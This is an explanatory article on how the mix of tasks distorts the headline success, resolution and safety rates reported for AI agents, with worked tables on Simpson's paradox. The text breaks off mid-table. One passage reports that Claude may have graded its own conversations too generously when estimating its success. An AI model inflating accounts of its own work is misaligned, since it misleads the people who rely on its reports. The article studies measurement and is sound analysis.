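# How Task Mix Distorts Reported Automation and Safety Rates of AI Systems

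## What automation and safety rates measure, and how the task mix moves them

People who build, sell or regulate AI systems usually use a percentage to describe how well a system works. A software company might publish the share of customer questions that its AI agent resolves, and an AI laboratory might publish the share of dangerous requests that its model refuses. (An agent is a model that takes actions, such as looking up an order or running a program, as well as writing text.) Each of these figures is a headline rate, which is the single percentage published for a system, averaged over all the tasks counted.

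A headline rate depends on two things: how well the system does on each kind of task, and the task mix, meaning the share of each kind among the tasks counted. Readers mostly want to learn about the system, but the mix alone can change the rate enough to make the better of two systems score lower than the worse one, and a reader who has only the percentage cannot detect this.

### Four common rates

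The usual figures in customer service are the resolution rate and the automation rate. The documentation for Fin, a support agent sold by the software company Intercom, illustrates both with a hypothetical client that has 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin gets the chance to answer in 500 of them and resolves 250. The resolution rate is the share of queries in which the agent solved the customer's problem. Fin's documentation calculates it over only the conversations in which the agent was involved, which gives 250 out of 500, or 50%. The automation rate is the share of all tasks that the system completes without human help, which is 250 out of 1,000, or 25%.

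Automation rates are also reported for AI research itself. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that its coding agents completed 46% without human intervention in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

On the safety side, a refusal rate is the share of requests in a set that a model declines. If testers send a model 200 requests for forbidden material and it declines 190, its refusal rate is 95%. Developers want a high rate on a set like that and a low one on harmless requests, so OpenAI tested its o3 model for both refusals of disallowed material and "overrefusals", which are refusals of harmless requests.

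To measure an attack success rate, testers draw up a list of harmful goals, say 100, and try to make the model comply with each, often through a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's training to refuse. If a judge rates 12 of the attempts successful, the rate is 12%. Comparisons of these rates are common, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of them use measurements too different to compare, so conclusions about which system is safer often lack support.

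### Share times rate

To see what the task mix does, sort the tasks into strata. A stratum is a group of tasks alike in difficulty, novelty or type, within which one can compare rates. The successes in the separate strata add up to the total number of successes. Dividing everything by the total number of tasks gives

headline rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where each w is a stratum's share of the tasks counted (the shares sum to 1) and each r is the system's success rate within that stratum. This is an identity and not a model of anything, so it holds for any way of sorting the tasks, provided each task goes into exactly one stratum. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, derive it with levels of difficulty as the strata.

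Developers often omit the task shares, but readers can sometimes estimate them from the published scores. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* gave scores, now old, for a research agent on GAIA, a test with questions at three levels of difficulty. With one attempt per question, the agent scored 74.29% at level 1, 69.06% at level 2 and 47.6% at level 3, and OpenAI reported an average of 67.36%. The agent would have averaged 63.65%, nearly four points lower, if the test had equal numbers of questions at each level, so the published average must give more weight to the easier questions. The identity implies that at most about 26% of the questions were at level 3.

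Strata can differ in subject rather than difficulty. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) grouped the questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) by how similarly a model treats them. They found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a science benchmark that also covers geography, physics and chemistry. On such a test, a model that has mastered biology and little else can outscore a model with broader competence.

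### The better agent with the lower rate

Imagine two support agents, A and B, with 1,000 tasks each. Most of A's tasks are easy, and most of B's are hard.

| | Easy tasks | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks | Hard tasks solved | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 900 | 810 (90%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 83% |
| Agent B | 400 | 380 (95%) | 600 | 210 (35%) | 59% |

The identity gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% for A and 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 35% = 59% for B. B is five points better on easy tasks and fifteen points better on hard ones, but its headline rate is 24 points lower. A manager who replaced B with A because of its higher headline rate would get worse service on both easy and hard tasks.

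This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every stratum disappears or reverses in the combined data. The British statistician Edward Simpson described the effect in 1951 but did not consider it a paradox. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) recounts that the effect got its name and its status as a paradox in the 1970s, and that it involves no logical contradiction. On a graph with the number of tasks on the horizontal axis and the number of successes on the vertical axis, a success rate is the slope of a line. A's record is a long, steep segment for the easy tasks followed by a short, shallow one for the hard tasks. B's record is a short, steep segment followed by a long, shallow one. Each of B's segments is steeper than the matching segment of A's, but the straight line from B's start to B's finish is flatter than A's because most of B's tasks are hard.

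The identity also shows when a reversal is possible. Each headline rate is a weighted average of the system's rates on easy and hard tasks, so it must lie between them. Whatever the mix, A's headline rate is between 20% and 90%, and B's is between 35% and 95%. These ranges overlap widely, so either system can have the higher headline rate, depending on their task mixes. If B had solved more than 90% of even its hard tasks, no mix could have put it behind A.

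A reversal also requires the two systems' task mixes to differ. If both systems face the same shares of easy and hard tasks, and one is better at both kinds, that system will also have the better overall rate. Giving every system the whole of one benchmark therefore prevents reversals on that benchmark. But when systems are tested on only some of the items, their mixes can differ. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds in simulations that simple averages can rank systems misleadingly when the systems are tested on sparse subsets of the items and the difficulty of those subsets is biased.

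Well-known reversals come from medicine and the social sciences, but pooled results can mislead in AI too. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be less biased on one attribute makes it more biased on others. The pooled results showed no such harm. Separating the questions by context revealed significant declines in fairness in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. Pooling hid this effect rather than reversing it, but even that may be a serious problem for a safety evaluation.

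### Changes over time

The comparison of A and B applies equally to one agent in two different months. Suppose B's abilities stay fixed, but its owner starts sending most hard tasks straight to human staff, so the mix moves from 400 easy and 600 hard tasks to 900 easy and 100 hard. B's headline rate rises by thirty percentage points, to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 35% = 89%.

A change in the counting rules can have the same effect. Until mid-2026, Fin's resolution rate included conversations in which the agent was active but had no chance to answer, for instance because the client had set it to pass certain topics to a person. The worked example above had 250 of these, so the resolution rate was 250 out of 750, or 33%, under the old definition and is 50% under the new one. In the terms of the identity, Intercom removed a stratum whose success rate was zero. It gave the sensible reason that such conversations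 don't test the agent's answers, and the automation rate is 25% under both definitions. But someone who compared an old resolution rate with a new one would see a large improvement even though the agent had not changed.

An agent can also improve without its headline rate changing. Suppose agent A improves until it matches B, solving 95% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones. Its users notice and trust it with more hard tasks, which raises the hard share of its work from 10% to 20%. Its new headline rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 35% = 83%, the same as before.

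Real deployments show signs of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers gave agents higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on, and that success rates generally rose within several bands of difficulty, using estimated human working time as a proxy. A single average over all the tasks would have combined the system's improvement with the effect of harder tasks. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) similarly reported that Fin's average resolution rate was 67% and had risen every month "even as Fin increasingly handles more complex queries". If the queries did become more complex, the average understates the improvement. But the company gave no rates by level of complexity alongside the claim, so readers have to take it on trust.

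Publishing rates by stratum only partly corrects for task mix, because the mix can also shift within a stratum. In OpenAI's November 2026 figures, the success rate on tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they assigned to the agents. Perhaps they had learned which three-hour tasks suit an agent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also lists better delegation choices as a possible cause, alongside stronger models.

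Such a shift was certainly possible. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of work monitoring training runs and 25% of work writing code to serve models. If a band held only these two kinds of work, at those rates, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 40% would lift the band's success rate from about 30% to about 47%. But that would be a drastic change in what researchers delegate, and the rate rose steeply in both bands, so better models probably account for much of the increase. The published percentages are not enough to determine how much.

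### Difficulty and novelty

The labels "easy" and "hard" conflate two properties, difficulty and novelty. Difficulty is how likely a task is to end in failure, judged independently of the system under test. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues define it as a quantity that rises as the expected performance of a "customary system" falls. If an evaluator instead labelled as hard whatever agent A got wrong, A's success rate on hard tasks would be zero by construction. Novelty is how far a task differs from what the system has already trained on or solved.

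Matching 1,000 invoices against a year of bank statements is a task high in difficulty and low in novelty. The work would take a clerk days, and every step is routine, but it is difficult because a single error spoils the result. If errors are independent, an agent that handles each invoice correctly 99.9% of the time gets all 1,000 right on only about 37% of attempts.

A shop changes its returns policy one morning, and a customer asks whether the new policy covers gift cards. Any employee who has read the memo can answer in ten seconds. An agent whose experience consists of thousands of conversations under the old policy may well give the old answer. The task is low in difficulty but high in novelty, and an evaluator who sorted tasks by how long they take humans would put it in the easiest stratum.

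Correcting for one property therefore does not correct for the other. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues make a similar distinction between performance lost because examples of the same kind are harder and performance lost because the kind of example has changed. They show that one can calculate a system's overall score on one mix from its results on another if the tasks within each difficulty level are of the same kind in both. This condition can hold when the tasks are merely harder on average, and then only the shares in the identity need to change. Unfamiliar tasks may also change the success rates within the strata, so the old rates are no longer reliable.

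### Which tasks the rate is about

A headline rate is always a rate over some population of tasks, even when no one names that population. It may be the fixed questions of a benchmark, last month's conversations at one company, or all the work that a laboratory's researchers do. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of population as a question to settle before any statistics. According to Executive Gov's summary, they distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which estimates performance across a broader population of similar questions.

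Averages that weight every task equally also imply a particular population of users. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models, defines its aggregate score as the average across tasks. This score describes a user who brings each task equally often, and presumably no such user exists. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes replacing equal weights with weights that reflect deployment. It also argues that Chatbot Arena, where users contribute the prompts, has a mix closer to real demand, but that an evaluator interested in business customers, for example, should still reweight the prompts to match them.

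An automation rate depends as much on the unit of counting as on the list of tasks. If an agent completes nine ten-minute tasks and fails one that takes eight and a half hours, it has completed 90% of the tasks but 15% of the working time. This is one reason that two well-known figures for AI research, Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46%, don't show which company has automated more of its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. By that measure, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's work in August 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by human working time and counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task under human supervision. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks within one band of length that researchers chose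 to delegate, and it counts a task only if the AI completes it without intervention.

A firm deciding whether to buy a customer service AI needs the resolution rate for its own customers' questions. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*, an older case study of Fin, gives an average resolution rate of 51% "out of the box", compared with the 86% in its title. The gap may come partly from how clients set up the product and partly from what their customers ask, so a buyer's own rate could be close to either number.

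Correcting a rate for its task mix means recalculating it with a different mix, and the right mix depends on whose tasks are in question. A shop whose customers mostly want to reset passwords can give hard tasks little weight. A bank that wants to hand over disputed payments should judge agent A by the 20% it manages on hard tasks rather than by its 83%. The standardisation methods that hospitals use also start by choosing a population.

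## Establishing what was counted and who chose the tasks

Before reweighting a rate for a different population, an analyst has to find out how the publisher calculated it. The numerator depends on the rule for what counts as a success and on who applies it. The denominator depends on which tasks the publisher kept in the count and on who sent them to the system.

### Resolution, containment and deflection

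Vendors of customer service agents quote several rates that sound alike. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate*, a guide for buyers, separates them. A conversation counts as resolved only if the agent solved the customer's problem and the customer doesn't need to contact support about it again. The containment rate is the share of conversations that never reach a person. The deflection rate is the share that the company diverts from its human staff. A conversation in which the customer gets a vague answer, gives up and closes the window therefore counts towards containment and deflection, but shouldn't count as a resolution.

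It is hard to tell whether an AI agent solved a customer's problem, because many customers never report back. A resolution is confirmed when the customer says the answer helped, perhaps by clicking a button. It is assumed when the customer stops writing after the agent's answer and doesn't ask for a person. That customer may have stopped because the answer worked, or because they lost patience and phoned instead. A company can catch some of these failures by checking whether the same customer returns with the same question, but it will miss anyone who switched to another company.

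According to Fin's guide, differences in how vendors define "resolved" can move reported rates by 20 to 30 percentage points. The guide also cites customer surveys by the research firm Gartner: vendors report that self-service resolves 65% of issues, while only 14% of customers felt that it had fully resolved theirs. Definitions alone probably don't explain that whole gap, since the two figures don't describe the same queue of customers. (Intercom also has a commercial interest in the point, because it markets Fin as a product that counts strictly.)

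A made-up queue isolates the effect of the definitions. Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 conversations in a month, and they end as follows.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The retailer's rules sent the customer straight to staff | 300 |
| The customer left before the agent answered | 100 |
| The agent answered and the customer confirmed that the problem was solved | 240 |
| The agent answered and the customer went silent | 180 |
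| The agent answered and the customer said it didn't help, then left | 60 |
| The agent answered, then passed the customer to staff | 120 |

The agent answered 600 of the 1,000 conversations, and 580 never reached a person. The retailer could publish any of these rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, among conversations the agent answered | 480 / 600 | 80% |
| Confirmed and assumed resolutions, among conversations the agent answered | 420 / 600 | 70% |
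| Deflection, among all arrivals | 580 / 1,000 | 58% |
| Confirmed and assumed resolutions, among all arrivals | 420 / 1,000 | 42% |
| Confirmed resolutions, among conversations the agent answered | 240 / 600 | 40% |
| Confirmed resolutions, among all arrivals | 240 / 1,000 | 24% |

A vendor could advertise an automation rate of 80% and a sceptical client could report 24%, even if they agreed on what happened in every conversation, because they count differently. Safety testers also have to choose how to count, for instance whether an attack success rate allows one attempt at each harmful goal or many.

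### Who decides that a task succeeded

Even with an agreed definition, someone has to apply it to each case. Fin's guide advises buyers to ask whether a vendor's system scores itself or is checked independently. The Remote Labor Index provides evidence that this matters. In this test, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, made the test.

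The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The developers adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall pass rate on four older models was close to the human rate of 3.3%. When they applied it to two newer models, it passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, where humans had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of those by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, where humans had passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did. Such a judge can help show which model is better, but it doesn't reliably measure how often a client would accept the work.

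One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such errors can arise. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it to notice this, and current agents are weak at that kind of work. An AI judge of code may do better, since it can often run the code. But a judge calibrated on last year's models may be wrong about this year's, so it needs new checks against human verdicts.

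### What the agent handled and what arrived

In the retailer's queue, dividing by 1,000 conversations instead of 600 lowers the confirmed rate from 40% to 24%. The smaller denominator is suited to comparing agents under the same setup, the main topic of Fin's *AI CS Part 1*, an article for support team managers.

A budget based on the resulting rate can be too low. The same article estimates the cost of an agent by multiplying a client's entire conversation volume by a 72% resolution rate, a method that is correct only if the agent takes part in every conversation. In its example, a client has 100,000 conversations a year and pays 99 cents for each AI resolution and about $10 for each conversation that a person handles. If the agent takes part in all of them, it resolves 72,000 for about $71,000 and staff handle 28,000 for $280,000, a total of roughly $351,000. If the client sends only half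 of its conversations to the agent, the same 72% rate yields 36,000 resolutions and staff handle the other 64,000, which brings the total to about $676,000, nearly twice as much.

The link between the two rates is simple:

automation rate = share of arrivals the agent handles × resolution rate among those it handles

If only confirmed resolutions count, the retailer's figure is 60% × 40% = 24%. Anyone given a resolution rate should therefore also ask for the other factor.

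The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the retailer lets the agent try 200 of the 300 conversations that used to go straight to staff. These are difficult, and customers confirm a solution in only 20 of them. The resolution rate falls from 40% to 32.5% (260 out of 800), while the automation rate rises from 24% to 26%. A manager whose target is the resolution rate has a reason not to make this change, even though it saves staff some work.

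An average over many clients depends on the mix of clients. Fin's guide puts typical resolution rates at 60–84% in online retail, where many customers ask about orders and returns, and at 35–55% in healthcare. A vendor that serves mostly online shops will publish a higher average than one that serves mostly hospitals, even if their products are equally good.

### Users who delegate what they expect to work

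According to Fin's guide, some vendors report rates only for the types of query that AI handles best. But case selection (any process that decides which tasks enter the count) doesn't require an intent to mislead. It happens whenever people sensibly give an agent the work it is likely to do well. OpenAI's two reports on the coding agents its researchers use are a good example because the company was fairly open about the problem.

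For the September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them between January and July. A task could count as a success even if a person had helped. Over the last six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band. OpenAI's charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

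Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes inflates the success rate if those tasks succeeded less often than the rest, and there is some reason to think they did. When a program comes with automatic tests, a classifier can easily determine whether the agent succeeded, and the agent can use the same tests to correct its mistakes. Open-ended analyses lack such tests. If the uncertain tasks were mostly open-ended, the charts overstate how often agents succeed across all the tasks researchers delegate.

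OpenAI published its second report in November, with an updated method. The new figures count only successes without human intervention. For two-to-four-hour tasks, EconoTimes reports that this rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The new figures can't be used to extend the September charts, because the stricter standard alone can lower the rate substantially. If agents succeed at 60% of the tasks in a band, but 55% of those successes needed a person to step in, the rate without intervention is 27%.

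The September report gives some support to OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they assigned. In January, research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent use, measured by the amount of text the agents processed or produced. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs. More monitoring would raise the average, since agents succeed at an estimated 79% of it, but the shift towards longer and higher-level tasks would probably lower the average. The net effect on the published rates could be an increase or a decrease, and part of it may cancel out within the bands.

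Anthropic (2026) found a similar problem in the January edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its Claude models. The company sampled a million consumer conversations and a million business transcripts, mostly from November 2025 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the attempt had succeeded. Anthropic fitted a line to these estimates and found that success fell to 50% at a task length of about 3.5 hours for business use and about 19 hours for consumer use. On a fixed set of tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the same model's success rate fell to 50% at two hours.

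Anthropic gave two reasons for the difference. Users can split a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, and they bring it tasks "that they're more confident will work". Claude may also have graded its own conversations too generously. The comparison can't separate these effects, so the 17 extra hours shouldn't all be attributed to selection. It still shows that a success rate from ordinary use can be very far from the rate on a fixed set of tasks, even for the same model.

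People also choose which model to give a task to. In the March edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reported that users picked Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for higher-paid work. Paying users of the Claude app used Opus 4 percentage points more than average for coding and 7 points less for tutoring, and the pattern was about twice as strong among business users. If higher-paid work is also harder for AI, comparing models by their success in everyday use would be biased against the most capable one. Anthropic also found higher success among people who had used Claude for longer. They may have learned to use it better, or people for whom it kept failing may have left.

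### When people withhold tasks

In these examples, selection mostly makes AI look better, but it can also make AI look worse. A randomised experiment doesn't necessarily prevent this, as METR (2026) found in a study of how much AI speeds up experienced programmers.

METR's first study, in early 2025, found that AI tools made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The nonprofit began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, who worked on more than 800 tasks in their own open-source projects. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. Random assignment is the standard way to prevent selection bias because, on average, it makes the tasks in the two groups equally hard.

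However, METR could assign only the tasks that developers submitted. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

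Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take four hours each with or without AI, and the other five each take ten hours by hand but two with AI. All ten would take 70 hours by hand and 30 with AI, a saving of 57%. Suppose the developer submits all five of the first kind to a study but only one of the second. Those six tasks would take 30 hours by hand and 22 with AI, so a perfectly run experiment would find a saving of about 27%. That figure is correct for the six submitted tasks, but it is less than half the saving across all ten.

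In the second study, METR estimated that working time fell by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for new ones. METR considers the estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for its size.

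Selection continued after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had told them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is worse than withholding tasks beforehand, because it makes the two groups differ in which tasks get finished. Developers also couldn't easily say how long each task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

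*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tries to account for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. The analyst deliberately chose values that favour high speed-ups and warned against treating the figure as a best guess. It is more useful as an indication of how much selection could plausibly matter.

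METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, which could persuade developers to submit all their tasks. It is also considering giving developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from choosing what to submit but would mean they were no longer doing their own work. Another option is to assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who most dislike working without AI would be even more likely to decline to take part.

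### The cases left for human staff

Task selection also changes the measured performance of the people who work alongside an agent. Suppose a support team receives 700 easy tickets and 300 hard ones in a month, and solves 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones at first contact. The company then introduces an agent, which takes 600 of the easy tickets and solves 90% of them. The staff handle the rest and solve the same share of each kind as before.

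| | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | Solved at first contact | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the agent | 700 | 300 | 845 | 84.5% |
| Staff, after the agent | 100 | 300 | 275 | 69% |
| Agent | 600 | 0 | 540 | 90% |

The staff are better than the agent at easy tickets, and nobody has tested the agent on hard ones. But a dashboard would show a 90% success rate for the agent and 69% for the staff, who would appear to have become much worse. First-contact success for the whole company has fallen from 84.5% to 81.5%. The change may still be worthwhile because agents are cheap, but a manager who replaced more of the staff based on the dashboard could do real damage.

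The staff will also seem slower. If an easy ticket takes five minutes and a hard one takes 25, their average time per ticket rises from 11 minutes to 20. The agent has taken 60% of the tickets but only 27% of the work, measured in staff time. *AI CS Part 1* explains to support managers that harder queries are often a small share of the volume and a larger share of the time.

OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance declined in 2026 as coding agents became good at troubleshooting them, and one team stopped holding the sessions. If the remaining visitors mostly bring problems that an agent has already failed to fix, the teams' success rate will probably fall even if they are as good at troubleshooting as before.

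### A fixed set of projects

Giving every system the same tasks keeps users' choices out of a rate. The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 projects from 23 areas of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The index's automation rate is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

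The top score was 2.5% when the index appeared and 15.8% in July 2026. The industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, using Anthropic's published comparisons, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on November 9, about twice the scores of Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The successive top scores of 2.5%, 15.8% and 41.3% correspond to 6, 38 and 99 of the 240 projects. Better delegation can't account for any of the increase, because nobody matches projects to a model's strengths, and a model that is bad at animation still has to attempt the animation projects.

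However, the test conditions have changed. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents better software for operating a computer and added a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client might. It also set a budget of $150 per project for the leading model, Fable 5, and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may therefore come from the setup rather than the models. This matters to readers who use the scores to measure progress in the models alone, but not to those who want to know what AI can do with good tools.

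The makers of the index also chose its 240 projects, picking self-contained work that an evaluator can compare with a finished product. Much paid work isn't like that, and Hinchcliffe rightly warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI will remove. The figure is close to OpenAI's 46% for research tasks of two to four hours, but only by coincidence. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and the freelance projects average about 25 hours of human work.

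These differences make it hard for outsiders to track the automation of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that there is no agreed measure of this automation and that each leading developer reports different statistics. If every developer used the same fixed set of tasks, their figures would be more comparable, but the set would gradually stop resembling researchers' actual work.

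### Counting every arrival

For a system already in use, the best remedy is to log every task when it arrives, before anyone decides who will handle it, and to count them all in the denominator. The log should include tasks that rules sent straight to staff, tasks that the agent handed off and tasks that the customer abandoned. Each task is then recorded as completed by the agent, not completed by the agent, or unknown. A task that the agent handed off counts as not completed by the agent even if staff later solved it. The agent may have been right to hand it off, but the company still had to pay a person.

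Work that people don't delegate to agents is harder to count in a research laboratory, because a researcher who does a job personally usually leaves no ticket. A laboratory could ask a random sample of researchers, at random times, what they are working on and whether an agent is doing it. The answers would give an estimate of how much work never reaches the agents, which a success rate on delegated tasks leaves out.

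The unclear outcomes need separate treatment. If N tasks arrived, the agent certainly completed s of them and u are unclear, then

s / N ≤ automation rate ≤ (s + u) / N

The lower bound is the automation rate if every unclear task failed, and the upper bound is the rate if they all succeeded. The retailer had 240 confirmed resolutions and 180 silent customers among 1,000 arrivals, so its automation rate lies between 24% and 42%. The 18-point gap is the share of unclear cases. A vendor that counts every silent customer as a resolution reports the upper bound.

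Dropping the unclear cases, as OpenAI did in its September charts, gives a number between the two bounds. For the retailer, it would be 240 out of 820, or 29%. That is a good estimate only if silent customers had their problems solved as often as the customers who remain in the count, and the retailer has no particular reason to believe they did.

Even wide bounds can be enough to show that a success rate changed. Suppose that OpenAI's November figures also left out uncertain outcomes, and that these made up 10% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in both months. March's 23% would then become a range from about 21% to 31%, and October's 46% a range from about 41% to 51%. The ranges don't overlap, so the success rate on delegated tasks must have risen, whatever happened in the uncertain cases. If more than about 19% of outcomes were uncertain in both months, the bounds alone could not rule out an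 unchanged rate.

When the bounds are too wide to be useful, an evaluator can investigate a random sample of the unclear cases. The retailer might contact 60 of its 180 silent customers. If all 60 reply and 20 say that the agent solved their problem, the best estimate is that it solved a third of the 180, or 60. The total is then 300 resolutions out of 1,000 arrivals, or an automation rate of 30%, with a sampling error of about two points either way. If instead 20 say their problem was solved, 20 say it wasn't and 20 don't reply, the evaluator can count the missing replies first as all unsolved and then as all solved, which gives a range from 30% to 36% before sampling error.

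None of this helps with tasks that were never logged. METR can't calculate such bounds for its second study because it has survey answers about how many developers held tasks back, but no list of those tasks or record of how long they took.

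## Splitting a rate by stratum to see whether a comparison holds

Once an analyst knows which tasks a rate covers, the next step is to compare the systems within each stratum. If the system with the higher headline rate also leads in every stratum, a different mix of those strata did not create its lead. Some of the best examples come from outside AI, because their full tables are public and it is clear why the groups differed.

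### Kidney stones of different sizes

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986) compared several treatments for kidney stones in Britain. Surgeons gave 350 patients open surgery and 350 percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a small puncture in the back. A treatment counted as successful if, three months later, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. The keyhole operation had the higher success rate overall, but dividing the patients by stone size changes the comparison.

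| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on both small and large stones. Its overall success rate was lower because more of its patients had large stones, which are harder to clear by either method. Doctors tried to avoid open surgery, with its risk of complications, unless the stones were large, so 75% of open surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of keyhole patients.

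Splitting the data leaves fewer patients in each comparison. The 95% confidence intervals for the six-point gap on small stones and the four-point gap on large ones both include zero, as does the interval for the overall gap. The study therefore doesn't establish that open surgery clears more stones, but the split does remove the keyhole operation's apparent advantage. A hospital might still prefer the keyhole operation because it is cheaper and less invasive.

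A third treatment, which breaks up stones with shock waves, succeeded in 92% of 328 patients. That rate has to be split in the same way before it can be compared with the other two.

### Departments with different admission rates

In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the 4,321 women. A gap that large was unlikely to arise by chance, and it looked like discrimination. The figures for the six largest departments are below.

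| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments. But 51% of the men had applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7% of the women. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. When the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues analysed all 85 departments in 1975, they found a significant bias against women in four and against men in six. After correcting for the departments' different rejection rates, they found a small overall bias in favour of women.

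The comparison doesn't come out the same way in every department, so a summary depends on how much weight each department gets. If men and women had both applied to the six departments in the same proportions as all applicants combined, the rates in the table imply that 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have been admitted. Nearly all of this four-point difference comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Across the other five departments, the same calculation gives 33% for both, so it is safer to conclude that the apparent bias against women disappears than that it reverses.

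### Patients of different ages

von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, found a more complete reversal in the first months of the pandemic. The case fatality rate is the share of confirmed cases that end in death. By 9 March 2020 it was 4.4% in Italy, while a large Chinese study from February had found 2.3%.

| Age | Italy: deaths / cases | Italy: rate | China: deaths / cases | China: rate |
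|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0 / 43 | 0% | 0 / 416 | 0% |
| 10–19 | 0 / 85 | 0% | 1 / 549 | 0.2% |
| 20–29 | 0 / 296 | 0% | 7 / 3,619 | 0.2% |
| 30–39 | 0 / 470 | 0% | 18 / 7,600 | 0.2% |
| 40–49 | 1 / 891 | 0.1% | 38 / 8,571 | 0.4% |
| 50–59 | 3 / 1,453 | 0.2% | 130 / 10,008 | 1.3% |
| 60–69 | 37 / 1,471 | 2.5% | 309 / 8,583 | 3.6% |
| 70–79 | 114 / 1,785 | 6.4% | 312 / 3,918 | 8.0% |
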